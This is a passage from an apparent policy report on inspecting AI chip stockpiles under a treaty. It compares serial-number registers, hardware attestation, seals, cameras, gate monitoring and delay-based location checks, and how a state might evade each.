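This works only for large shortages. If 1,000 of the 100,000 chips were missing, inspectors would need about 300 checks, or 30 at each site, for a 95 percent chance of finding a gap. The checks at each site would take two people five hours, long enough for chips to travel between the sites in a pair. The inspectors would then need larger teams or someone watching the doors.

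## Can serial numbers reveal a chip that was counted twice?

Serial numbers can reveal a chip that was counted twice if inspectors can check them against a register that the state finalized before it knew which site they would visit. If the state has borrowed a tenth of the chips at a site, reading 45 serial numbers there gives inspectors about a 99 percent chance of finding a chip that belongs elsewhere. Without such a register, inspectors could only compare the numbers they read at different sites, and reading 45 at each of two sites would expose the same loan about 2 percent of the time. Serial numbers cannot expose a recalled chip, because it has the right number.

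### The numbers on a server and its chips

An eight-chip server has several identifiers from different companies. The server's maker, such as Dell or Supermicro, gives the whole machine a serial number, which is on a label on the case and in the server's management system. Nvidia gives each accelerator module its own serial number, which is on the board and stored in the board's memory, so staff can also read it on a screen. Nvidia's software also reports a longer code for each GPU, which is not on any label.

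Reading the label on a server's case takes seconds, but reading the label on a module inside usually requires somebody to switch the server off, slide it out and remove its covers. Software can list every module in a data center within minutes, but the operator controls the computers that produce this list and could alter it. Inspectors could use the list to plan their visit, then open a sample of servers to check it.

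Registering only the servers would not be enough, because technicians can take the modules out and leave the cases in their racks. The register should therefore record the server and socket of each module, and the rack and position of each server. An inspector could then look for a particular module in, say, the fifth socket of the third server in rack 14.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests a looser register that would list each chip's identifier, the company that bought it, and the place or country where it is in use. If the register listed only the country, it could not reveal that one site had borrowed chips from another in the same country.

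The United States already has something closer to a site-by-site register for a few foreign data centers. It approves some operators in advance to receive controlled chips, and Avellar and Grunewald note that these operators must keep inventory logs and report twice a year. A five-month-old report would be a poor guide to what should be in a rack today, but the logs could support more frequent reports.

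### From the list to the floor, and from the floor to the list

To check for missing chips, inspectors can pick an entry in the register and ask to see the chip. They can also pick a chip and look for its entry, to check for chips that the state has not reported at that site. Baker includes both checks in his hypothetical inspection system.

Both checks can detect borrowed chips. Suppose a site lists 10,000 chips, but 1,000 of the chips in its racks are borrowed from another site. Inspectors who go to a random listed position have a one in ten chance of finding a chip with the wrong serial number, and they have the same chance of finding a borrowed chip if they pick one at random from the racks and look up its number.

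The checks give different results if the state leaves the gaps open. Looking up the 9,000 chips still in the room reveals nothing, because they are all on the site's list, but going through the list shows that one in ten of the listed positions is empty. If the site instead holds 1,000 chips too many, every listed chip is in its place, and only a check that starts with the chips on the floor can find the extra ones.

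If inspectors split 45 checks almost evenly between the two directions, they still have a 99 percent chance of finding a borrowed chip. The 22 checks that start from the list also give them a 90 percent chance of noticing open gaps. Splitting the checks is therefore better than doing them all in one direction.

Inspectors should walk to the chip's listed position themselves. If they read out a serial number and wait for staff to bring the chip, someone in the next room can print that number and stick it on another module. Staff have even less opportunity to do this if the inspector starts by picking a machine on the floor and then checks its serial number against the list.

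### Why two small samples rarely contain the same chip

Suppose there is no register, and the state shows the same 1,000 chips at two sites on different days. Each site appears to have 10,000 chips, and inspectors read the serial numbers of 45 at each. They have a 0.45 percent chance of reading any particular shared chip at each site, so the chance that they read it at both is about one in 49,000. With 1,000 shared chips, the expected number of repeats is only 0.02.

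In general, if s chips appear at both sites and inspectors read n of the N chips at each, the expected number of repeats is

s × (n/N)²

and the chance of at least one repeat is about

1 − e^(−s × (n/N)²)

where e is about 2.718. The number of readings is squared, so doubling it makes repeats four times as likely. For a 95 percent chance of a repeat, the expected number has to be about three, which takes roughly 550 readings at each site.

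| Readings at each site | Expected repeats between two sites | Chance of at least one repeat | Chance of finding a borrowed chip at one site with a closed register |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0.02 | 2% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10% | Over 99.9% |
| 200 | 0.4 | 33% | Over 99.9% |
| 550 | 3 | 95% | Over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

If it takes an inspector ten minutes to open a server and read one chip, 45 readings take seven and a half hours of work, and 550 take 92 hours. Inspectors would have to do 92 hours of work at each site.

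Reading the labels on the server cases would be quicker and wouldn't require opening anything. If the borrowed chips stay in their servers, the same 125 servers appear among the 1,250 at each site, and reading about 195 labels at each site gives a 95 percent chance of finding at least one label at both. But a state that expected this could swap the labels or put the modules into other servers.

Even these figures are too optimistic, because the state can react to what inspectors read. Staff will normally escort the inspectors and can write down which chips they read. Of the 45 chips read at the first site, four or five would be borrowed. If the state leaves those out when it fills the next site, the inspectors will never see the same serial number twice. To prevent this, they would have to read nearly every chip at every site, or keep the staff from knowing which chips they read.

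### What a closed register adds

A register lets inspectors check each chip's serial number against the entries for every site. They can then detect a borrowed chip the first time they read it, because the register lists it at another site, instead of having to read the same chip twice.

Checking serial numbers against a closed register removes much of the need for simultaneous inspections. In the earlier comparison of inspection plans, counting 50 chips at one random site had no chance of catching a state that spread its gaps evenly and borrowed chips from the partner site. Adding the register check raises that chance to 99 percent, and the inspectors need only one team.

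The state could no longer hide its gaps by borrowing, so it would probably leave them all at one site. A visit to one random site would then have a one in ten chance of finding the shortage, and ten such visits would have a 65 percent chance. Visiting several sites still helps, but the visits don't have to be at the same time.

A detailed register also makes lying harder. In Baker's example, Russia reports how many long-range missiles it has at each base, so one visit can prove the report false. A single national total would be hard to disprove without knowing about many bases. Likewise, a state that lists 100,000 chips by site and position makes 100,000 claims that inspectors can test separately.

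Detailed reports can also contradict other records. Syria told the IAEA that it had bought large quantities of the mineral barite to shield radiation therapy rooms in hospitals, but the shipping documents listed its purpose as acid filtration. Syria also stopped the deliveries after the destruction of a building that the IAEA thought was very likely a secret reactor. Inspectors of AI chips could similarly compare the register with invoices, repair records or insurance claims.

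### Closing every list at the same time

The register only helps if the state can't change it after learning which site the inspectors will visit. Suppose the inspectors choose site A, which is missing 1,000 chips. The state trucks in 1,000 chips from site B, then changes the register to list those chips at A and A's missing chips at B. Each site still has 10,000 entries, and every chip at A matches its entry. B is now missing 2,000 chips, but no inspector is there to find out.

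The lists for all the sites must also describe the same moment. If A's list is from March 1 and B's is from March 15, the state can put the same 1,000 chips on both and claim that it moved them on March 8. If both lists describe midnight on March 1, no chip should appear on both, and a computer can search all 100,000 entries for duplicates before anybody visits a site.

Finding no duplicate serial numbers does not prove that all the listed chips are in the data centers. The state still knows the serial numbers of the 10,000 chips it has diverted and would include them in its lists. But it must then declare a position for each of those chips, and inspectors can go there and look.

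Chips in transit at midnight need a separate list. Baker's hypothetical agreement limits how long chips may be in transit between declared places. The transit list could give each chip's destination and latest arrival date. Without a deadline, a state could list missing chips as in transit indefinitely.

A practical system might close all the lists every midnight and let inspectors name a site the next morning. They would compare the chips at the site with the previous night's list, allowing for any shipments that the operator had announced days earlier. Large data centers would mostly export their lists automatically from inventory software they already use.

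Some states would not want to give foreigners a complete inventory every night. They could instead send a cryptographic hash of each site's list, which is a short code calculated from the list. The hash does not reveal what is on the list, but changing even one entry would produce a different hash. Once inspectors named a site, the state would hand over that site's list, and the inspectors could check that it produced the same hash. Without more elaborate cryptography, however, they could not search for duplicates on lists they had not seen.

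### How New START kept track of missiles

New START used much the same combination of serial numbers, dated lists and reports of movements. Each country gave every missile and heavy bomber covered by the treaty a unique identifier, normally its production serial number. Inspectors could read the identifiers at a base and compare them with those the inspected country had declared.

The two countries exchanged full data twice a year, and the public totals described their forces on March 1 and September 1. Between exchanges they notified each other of changes. For example, a country had to give 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fueled missile left the factory, and report when it arrived. They had sent each other more than 25,000 notifications by early 2023, when Russia suspended its participation.

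New START shows that rival governments can run such a register for years. It provides less evidence about how well the serial numbers would resist forgery, since each country applied them to its own missiles. The treaty did not depend on the numbers alone, because each side could also count the other's missile silos and submarines by satellite, but satellites cannot count the chips inside a data center.

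An AI chip register would also be far larger. New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, while the ten sites in the example list 100,000 chips. A computer can easily handle that many entries, but people will make more mistakes keeping them up to date. The IAEA has some experience with larger numbers of similar objects. Baker notes that the IAEA uses serial numbers to track assemblies of nuclear fuel rods.

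### Repairs and clerical errors

Some serial numbers won't match even at sites where no one is cheating. Technicians replace broken modules, send the old ones back to the manufacturer and sometimes forget to update the inventory. Inspectors need to distinguish these cases from diversion, and the kind of mismatch is a good first clue.

| What inspectors find | Innocent cause | Possible deception | What to check next |
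|---|---|---|---|
| A chip that belongs to another site | A transfer nobody recorded | Borrowing | Whether the other site has a gap |
| A chip on no list | A replacement part or a typing error | A chip the state never reported | Repair records and similar serial numbers |
| A listed chip missing from its position | A repair or a move within the building | Diversion | Shipping records and the repair site |
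| The same number on two chips | A label on the wrong part | A copied label | The number in each chip's memory |

A mistyped serial number usually differs from a real one by a character or two and matches no other chip, while a borrowed chip's number exactly matches an entry for another site. Finding three chips that are all listed at the same other data center is therefore a much stronger reason for suspicion than finding three mistyped numbers.

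Chip replacements seem too rare to hide a large diversion. *Story of Two GPUs* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,056 Nvidia GPUs in a research computer at the University of Illinois. Staff replaced four of its 448 A100s over 895 days because they would not start, and two of its 608 H100s over 146 days because of memory faults. Six replacements in 11.7 million hours of GPU operation is a rate of about 0.45 percent a year.

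That rate is based on only six cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1 percent. The H100s alone had a rate of about 0.8 percent. The study also leaves out the testing period before the machine entered service, when staff replaced faulty hardware, so a new data center would probably have more mismatches at first. The GPUs were busy only about half the time on average, so chips that train models around the clock might fail more often.

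At a replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, a site with 10,000 chips would replace 45, or about four a month. If the operator updated the register only once a month, the chance of finding one of those four in a sample of 45 would be just under 2 percent, and the chance of finding two or more would be about one in 7,000. If the state had borrowed 1,000 chips, inspectors would find at least two of them 95 percent of the time. Inspectors could therefore resolve a single mismatch through paperwork, but stop all movement and check more chips if they found two.

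Record-keeping errors would cause more trouble than broken chips. If one entry in 200 contained an error, a sample of 45 would include at least one error 20 percent of the time, and two or more 2 percent of the time. Operators can avoid most of these errors by scanning barcodes instead of typing. Inspectors could also hold a trial inspection first, without penalties, to let operators correct their lists.

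If a state said that 1,000 of a site's 10,000 chips had gone for replacement, that would be more than 22 years' worth of replacements at the Illinois rate, and ten years' worth even at 1 percent a year.

### Recalled chips and false labels

Matching serial numbers can't detect recall, because the chips inspectors see are the ones on the list. It can also miss borrowed chips that carry the serial numbers of the missing ones. Avellar and Grunewald call this "serial-number swapping", and the Supermicro defendants allegedly did something similar with replicas.

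Relabeling takes time. The state can print labels for all ten sites in advance, but it doesn't know which ones to use until inspectors name a site. If inspectors read only the serial numbers on the cases, 20 crews, each taking ten minutes per server, can relabel 125 servers in about an hour. If inspectors open the servers and read the numbers on the modules, and each server takes an hour to relabel, the same crews need more than six hours. The state may not have that long, although more crews would shorten the job.

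The state could also alter the number shown on the screen, since it controls the server's software. Inspectors could start the machine with their own software, but the number would still be only stored data. Mobile phones have a similar weakness. IAPS describes how phone networks check each phone's identification number against a list of stolen phones and refuse service to any that match. A thief who changes the number can get around the list.

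### How attestation proves which chip is present

Attestation replaces the serial number with a private key that never leaves the chip. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the mathematically linked public key can check the signature. Forging a signature would require the private key.

*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025) describes Nvidia's version, in which each GPU has a unique identity key built permanently into the hardware. An inspection using it would go roughly as follows:

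1. The inspector's computer sends the chip a challenge, which is a long random number that nobody has used before.
2. The chip puts the number into a report, along with measurements of its built-in software, and signs the report with an attestation key.
3. The inspector's computer collects a chain of five certificates. They link the attestation key to the chip's permanent identity key, and the identity key to Nvidia's own master key.
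4. The computer checks each signature in the chain, the signature on the report, and that the report contains the right random number.
5. The inspector looks up the chip's identity in the register.

The random number stops the state from replaying a genuine answer it recorded earlier. A chip borrowed from another site could not produce the right answer, regardless of its label, because it has a different key. The non-working replicas in the Supermicro case could not have produced any answer.

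The last step works only if the register contains each chip's public key or identity certificate. Nvidia designed its system mainly for customers who rent computing power and want proof that they are sending their data to a genuine, correctly configured machine. Such a customer doesn't need to know which of 10,000 genuine GPUs responded, but an inspector does. The inspectorate could record the certificates when the chips left the factory or when it first counted the chips at each site.

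Attestation does not prove that the chip is in the server in front of the inspector, because a hidden connection could pass the challenge to the real chip in another city and send back its answer. Inspectors should unplug the server from every network and connect their own computer directly to it before sending the challenge. They should also open some of the servers to look for hidden radio equipment.

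Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen and attestation to confirm the result, since attestation takes more time and effort. For example, inspectors could read several hundred labels and request attestation from 45 of those chips.

### What current chips offer

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after the H100, also support attestation. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a remote user can check both the GPU and the server's main processor before sending any data. The hardware encrypts the data in the processor's memory and on the links between the chips.

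The checks do not yet cover everything in a server with several GPUs. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) reports that a user cannot get proof of which program controls the switches between the GPUs, or how that program has set the switches to route data. This gap matters little for counting chips, but would matter more under a treaty that limited how many chips could work together as one machine.

A more basic limit is that attestation only works when the chip is powered on, so chips in storage or on a truck can't respond to a challenge until someone unpacks them and switches them on. A treaty could require every storage site to keep a test bench for checking its chips.

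The key must also be hard to extract. If the state can copy a missing chip's key into another device, that device will pass the identity check while the real chip is used elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart identify key extraction as the main security problem for chips that report their location, and the same is true of chips that prove their identity. They also warn that existing chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced government.

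Published attacks suggest the concern is realistic. In October 2025, academic researchers described TEE.fail, an attack in which they connected inexpensive equipment to a server's memory and extracted the attestation key of its main processor, made by Intel. They did not attack the key built into the GPU. But the attack shows that someone with physical access to a machine can sometimes defeat protections that stop remote attackers, and a state has unlimited physical access to its own data centers.

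To hide a large diversion, the state would need to copy the key of every missing chip that inspectors might choose. If a specialist could extract one key a day, 50 specialists would need 200 working days to copy the keys of 10,000 chips. A government could do that, but extracting the keys might damage some of the chips, and inspectors could look for signs of tampering on the chips that stayed behind.

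Both sides must also trust the chip's maker. China might suspect that Nvidia had kept copies of the private keys or could issue false certificates under pressure from the US government, and the United States would have similar doubts about a Chinese maker. If both sides recorded every chip's public key at a joint first count, they could detect a false certificate for a new key, because that key would not be in the record. This would not help if the maker had secretly kept copies of the private keys.

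*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes a way to recognize a GPU without relying on its maker. The method measures small timing differences in how the GPU accesses its memory, which earlier research had shown can tell devices apart. Inspectors could in principle record these differences at the first count and measure them again on later visits. Before a treaty relied on them, someone would have to test whether they stay the same for years and whether a state could imitate them.

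## Can seals, cameras and remote checks replace surprise visits?

Seals, cameras and monitored gates can replace many surprise visits, because they record what moved while no inspector was there. A state with a week's warning can bring its chips back, but it can't mend a broken seal or erase footage that inspectors already hold. Remote checks on a chip's location don't require foreign inspectors in the building, but they can't distinguish a declared site from a covert one a few kilometers away, and they miss chips that are switched off.

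### Seals on servers and doors

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened whatever it secures, but it doesn't keep anyone out. The IAEA's traditional seal is a small metal cap that locks over the two ends of a wire. Inspectors record unique markings inside the cap before they use it, then later remove the seal and compare the markings to check that nobody has replaced it with a copy. Electronic seals send light through a loop of optical fiber and log the time whenever someone opens the loop.

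In a data center, inspectors could thread the loop through a server's lid and the frame of its rack. Staff could then not open the server or slide it out without breaking the seal, but the server could keep running. If the seal is intact, nobody can have lent the chips inside to another site, or used them at a covert site and brought them back. Seals also prevent substitution if inspectors test the chips before sealing the server, since they might otherwise be sealing replicas.

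Repairs would break many of the seals. Few chips need replacing, but servers also need new fans, drives and memory. If staff opened each of the site's 1,250 servers once a year on average, they would break three or four seals a day.

Inspectors who returned after a month would find about 100 servers with broken seals, few enough to open and check. If the state had also removed 125 servers to lend their 1,000 chips, they would find more than twice as many. After a year, almost two-thirds of the servers would have broken seals, and inspectors could learn little from them about where most of the chips had been.

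Sealing whole racks instead of individual servers takes fewer seals, but each seal doesn't last as long. With four servers in a rack, staff would break each seal about every three months. They would break a seal on the door of a data hall on the first day. Door seals make more sense for storerooms, emergency exits and unused loading docks.

Scher and Thiergart group seals with other ways of making chips tamper-evident. They rate the feasibility of these methods as "high", meaning that they know of no major technical obstacle, and estimate that the methods would take one to five years to design and put in place. They have low confidence in most of their ratings, which assume political will comparable to the US response to the September 11 attacks.

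A government could also practice opening seals without leaving a trace, and it would have weeks between visits to tamper with the real ones. Inspectors could make this harder by using several types of seal and replacing a random selection at each visit.

### What cameras must cover

Cameras can show what happened when a seal broke. Scher and Thiergart want them pointed at the chips to reveal whether anyone removes, adds or modifies hardware. Data centers already have security cameras, but Scher and Thiergart think inspectors would more likely install their own. It matters who controls the camera, because the auditor in the Supermicro case allegedly accepted photos and videos from one of the smugglers.

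If one camera can cover ten racks, a site with 313 racks needs 32 cameras for the fronts and another 32 for the backs. Together they would record more than 1,500 hours of video a day, so software would have to pick out the moments when someone opens a rack. Putting cameras only at the exits would be cheaper, but they would miss servers moved between halls and modules carried out in bags.

The cameras must also keep working. At the speeds assumed earlier, a crew needs half an hour to remove a server, so inspectors should check the serial numbers in any row that was out of view for longer than that.

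A state might instead feed the inspectors fake footage. Avellar and Grunewald warn that AI can now generate convincing video in real time. They suggest cameras that hold a cryptographic certificate, so inspectors know which device the footage came from. A certificate can't prove the scene is real, since someone could put a screen in front of the lens. Avellar and Grunewald therefore also want every camera to be in view of another. They also suggest adding laser scanners, which nuclear inspectors use to detect movement around guarded items.

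Suitable cameras may be hard to buy. The IAEA's cameras are housed in tamper-indicating containers but are not on general sale. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a commercial model, the Axis Q6078-E, which supports certificates, but they could not confirm that it marks its footage with the time and place.

Where fixed cameras aren't possible, Avellar and Grunewald propose video walkthroughs, in which staff carry a camera through the building on an auditor's instructions. The auditor might ask them to open a particular server or hold up a code, to show that the video is live. This saves travel but, like an in-person visit, shows only what is there at the time. A state with eight hours' notice could fill any gaps with chips from another data center before the call.

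### Watching the gates

Borrowed and recalled chips have to pass through a site's gates, so inspectors could check everything that enters or leaves. The United States and the Soviet Union monitored the gates of missile plants under the 1987 INF Treaty, which banned their intermediate-range ground-launched missiles. American inspectors lived beside a plant at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one at Magna in Utah. They checked vehicles and containers large enough to hold a banned missile. START I, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, continued the monitoring at Votkinsk.

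New START dropped continuous monitoring at Russia's Votkinsk missile factory, reportedly because Russia wanted the inspectors gone and considered the arrangement one-sided. Russia was still building missiles there, while the United States had no comparable production to monitor. The treaty's requirement of 48 hours' notice before a new missile left the factory partly made up for the loss. A chip treaty might face the same objection if one side had most of the data centers.

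Scher and Thiergart cite the START I rules as a precedent and rate gate monitoring for data centers as highly feasible within two years. They think a site's existing fences and cameras would probably be enough if both sides could monitor them.

Having people watch a site's two entrances around the clock instead would take 2,190 eight-hour shifts a year, or 21,900 for the ten sites in the example. That is about 15 times the effort of inspecting all ten sites every month. X-ray scanners could do much of this work, but they would have to screen bags as well as trucks.

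Gate monitoring catches both recall and borrowing between sites. It can also catch the start of a substitution, when the real chips leave. It doesn't catch borrowing between halls inside the fence, so inspectors would still need cameras or seals for that.

### What the travel time of a signal proves

A delay-based check limits how far away a chip can be. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge and times the signed answer. No signal can travel faster than light, so the chip's distance is at most

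d = c × (t − p) / 2

where c is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond, t is the time until the answer arrives, and p is the shortest time in which the chip could produce it. The division by two is there because the signal travels both ways.

Suppose the answer arrives after 3 milliseconds and the chip needs at least 1 millisecond to sign it. The signal then spent at most 2 milliseconds traveling to the chip and back, so the chip is within 300 kilometers of the server. If the state had secretly found a way to sign in half a millisecond, the chip could be up to 375 kilometers away.

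Using several landmark servers narrows the area, because the chip must be inside every server's circle. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* rules out a claimed location if it falls outside any one of the circles. Signals take detours and wait at busy routers, which makes the circles larger than they need to be. These delays can keep the method from ruling out a false location, but they can't make it reject a true one.

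A state can delay a chip's reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. Avellar and Grunewald also mention that a state could use private high-speed cables to make a distant chip seem closer. That works if inspectors estimate distance from ordinary internet speeds, but not if they use the speed of light. A state could also take over a landmark server, or copy a chip's key into a decoy that stays behind when the real chip leaves.

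Even a location measurement that nobody has tampered with is too coarse to identify a building. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, puts the accuracy at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). The method can help show that a chip hasn't left the country, which is mostly what export controls require, but it can't distinguish a declared data center from a covert one in a nearby suburb.

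### How often to check, and what silence means

The interval between checks must be shorter than the shortest relocation time, or a chip could start work elsewhere before it missed a check. If the covert site is an hour's drive away, moving a server and switching it on takes at least three hours and 45 minutes. With a check at noon every day, the state could move the server out after one check, use it for 16.5 hours and return it before the next. With weekly checks, it could use the server 96 percent of the time. With hourly checks, the server would miss at least three before it was running at the covert site.

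Computers can easily handle hourly checks, which come to about 28 a second for the 100,000 chips in the example. A missing reply is harder to interpret, because a chip that is switched off, in a box or on a truck can't respond. Avellar and Grunewald point out that the method would therefore miss any diversion between export and installation.

Chips can also fail to respond for legitimate reasons. If 1 percent of the chips at a 10,000-chip site were off for maintenance at any time, 100 would not respond. A state could hide a few dozen missing chips among them, but another 1,000 would be obvious. The state might then declare those 1,000 to be in storage, and inspectors would have to visit to check the boxes.

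### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already has software that uses the method, an optional service announced in December 2025 for monitoring a company's GPUs across its data centers. According to Tom's Hardware, Reuters reported that the service could also estimate the GPUs' location from the delay in their communication with Nvidia's servers. PC Guide adds that this was said to be about as accurate as locating a computer by its internet address.

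The service is now called Fleet Intelligence. Customers install a small program on each server, which sends data about the chips to Nvidia. Nvidia says it uses attestation to verify the chips' integrity once a day or on demand. The check works on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips but not on the Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia's description doesn't cover how the software measures location, or how often.

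On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. Neoclouds are companies that specialize in renting out AI chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the software already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs and that Nvidia will continue to check customers' sites in person. Nvidia has given no start date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, hasn't disclosed any penalties.

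The software might catch a smuggler who has to keep Nvidia's goodwill. A treaty would need more than this software, because the inspected state would control the computers that run it, and the other side might not trust an American company's servers.

### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of monitoring for exported chips. Lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. As of early December 2026 it is not yet law, but House and Senate leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill, and the last senator whose consent they needed gave it on December 3, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress must still pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century.

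In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him that the company could do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

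The Act might not require location checks. Avellar and Grunewald quote a version that calls for "mechanisms that implement location verification". The version the committee approved is looser and doesn't force companies to install tracking technology, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026). Eastland says the bill now before Congress would require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

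One option in the committee's version is a "periodic" audit at the customer's site. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the word doesn't require random or short-notice visits, so a company could rearrange its hardware before the auditors came. Rehman has no legal training, but the objection is sound as a point about inspections. The Commerce Department could fix this in its rules, which it would have up to a year to issue under the committee's version.

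### Asking every chip at once

Inspectors could also challenge every declared chip without warning, all within the same few minutes. Challenging 100,000 chips in five minutes would mean handling about 333 responses a second. No chip could move between sites in that time, so this would work like a surprise inspection of the whole country.

If the keys were secure, each valid answer would prove that a different registered chip was switched on and within a certain distance of a landmark, so borrowed chips couldn't answer for missing ones. The state would also have no time to bring chips back, as it would have if inspectors challenged one site at a time on a predictable schedule.

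The state could best counter this by connecting the covert site to the network so that the missing chips could respond from there. At the best accuracy, the covert site would have to be within about 32 kilometers of the declared one for this to work. Inspectors and intelligence agencies would then need to search about 3,200 square kilometers around each declared site instead of the whole country.

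Published designs, such as the one in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (Tee and Happel, 2026), check each chip periodically but don't check all chips at the same moment. Tee and Happel want to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences instead of secret keys, which a state might extract. The inspectorate's server sends the chip a number called a seed. Parts of the chip then all try to update a shared counter at once, and the order in which they succeed depends on both the seed and the individual chip. The server compares this "fingerprint" with recordings made before the chip was sold.

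Tee and Happel tested the method on 24 Nvidia H200s. One run identified the right chip 98.8 percent of the time, and taking the better of two runs raised that to 100 percent. They caution that nobody knows whether the fingerprints survive transport, temperature changes or years of use. The test was also small. At the single-run error rate, checking 100,000 chips once would produce about 1,200 wrong identifications.

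Timing is a bigger problem when inspectors are verifying a chip's location. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which inspectors have to subtract from the delay. If a state could make the calculation 1 percent faster, it would gain 29 milliseconds, enough to hide the chip more than 4,000 kilometers away.

Recording the fingerprints would also take time, because each seed is safe to use only once. In the test, recording took eight runs per seed. At that rate, preparing a chip for a year of daily checks would take a little over two hours, and preparing it for a year of hourly checks would take about 56 hours.

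### Calling in chips at random

For export controls, Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, which need neither special hardware nor inspectors in the data center. The US Commerce Department would pick chips from a central register and give their owners 24 to 48 hours to deliver them to an embassy. Embassy staff would check each chip and return it. A late or missing chip would lead to an investigation.

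The deadline limits only how far the chip can be from the embassy, and the limit is loose. If removing the chip takes an hour, a 24-hour deadline leaves 23 hours for travel. A truck averaging 80 kilometers an hour could bring it from 1,840 kilometers away, and a plane from much farther. Avellar and Grunewald want owners to use an established courier such as FedEx, to make it harder to ship chips from an unauthorized place. But a state could drive the chip to its declared site and have the courier collect it there.

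The requests therefore work well against chips that have permanently left the country. If a tenth of the 100,000 chips in the example were abroad and could not be brought back, 45 requests would have a 99 percent chance of including at least one of them. If those chips were instead at a covert site in the same country, the state could return every one that inspectors asked for, and the requests would have no chance of exposing the diversion. Embassy staff would detect a replica or a relabeled chip if they knew how to test it.

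The 45 requests would barely affect owners, who would already be replacing about 450 of the 100,000 chips each year at the rate in the Illinois study. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest lending owners spares while the chips are away. The embassies would have more to do, since they would need secure storage and trained staff. The plan also suits chips in separate modules better than those in a 72-chip rack, where the operator might have to send a whole 29-kilogram tray.

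### Access to the building or trust in the chip

The table compares the measures. The readiness column gives Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates where they rated the measure.

| Measure | Borrowing | Recall | Substitution | Access needed | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seals on servers | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it, if inspectors test the chips first | Visits to the halls | High feasibility, 1–5 years |
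| Cameras on racks | Catches it | Catches it | Catches swaps made in view | Permanent view of the halls | Similar cameras already in nuclear use |
| Gate monitoring | Misses moves within the site | Catches it | Catches real chips leaving | Permanent presence or sensors at the gates | High feasibility, under 2 years |
| Delay-based checks | Catches it if the sites are far enough apart | Misses nearby covert sites | Catches it, unless the state copies the key | None in the building | High feasibility, 2–4 years |
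| Simultaneous challenge | Catches it, if the keys are secure | Misses nearby covert sites | Catches it, unless the state copies the key | None in the building | Depends on the same hardware as delay checks |
| Random return requests | Misses it if the missing chip can arrive in time | Misses it within the deadline | Catches it if staff test the chip | None in the building | New, but possible in about a year |

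Delay-based checks look cheapest. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the software would cost under $1 million and the landmark servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. IAPS estimates that such a system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. Both estimates are below the roughly €14 million a year for monthly inspections of all ten sites. However, they are for systems meant to catch smugglers, and neither includes the cost of securing chips against a government that can take them apart.

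Scher and Thiergart estimate that designing chips secure enough for that would take at least two years, and that the new chips would make up a large share of those in use more than a year later. Inspectors could instead enclose existing chips in a tamper-proof box with a small security processor, which Scher and Thiergart estimate would take one to two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Each side would also have to be sure that the other had not built a secret weakness into the box.

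The main argument for relying on access is that seals, cameras and gates avoid that wait and work on old chips, unconnected chips and chips from any maker. A foreign engineer can also inspect a fence or a camera far more easily than the circuits inside a processor.

Relying on hardware may be more politically acceptable. A government that would never allow foreign cameras in a military data center might let its chips respond to a remote challenge that reveals only their rough location. Remote checks also scale better, since checking another 100,000 chips mostly means sending more messages.

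Scher and Thiergart recommend pursuing both, starting with physical inspection. Avellar and Grunewald would run delay-based checks constantly as a first screen, then use video, and reserve on-site visits for high-risk exports and anomalies. That order makes sense against smugglers, who often send chips to another country. But if a state had a covert site near a declared one, the delay-based checks would detect nothing unusual, so inspectors should not wait for an anomaly before they visit.
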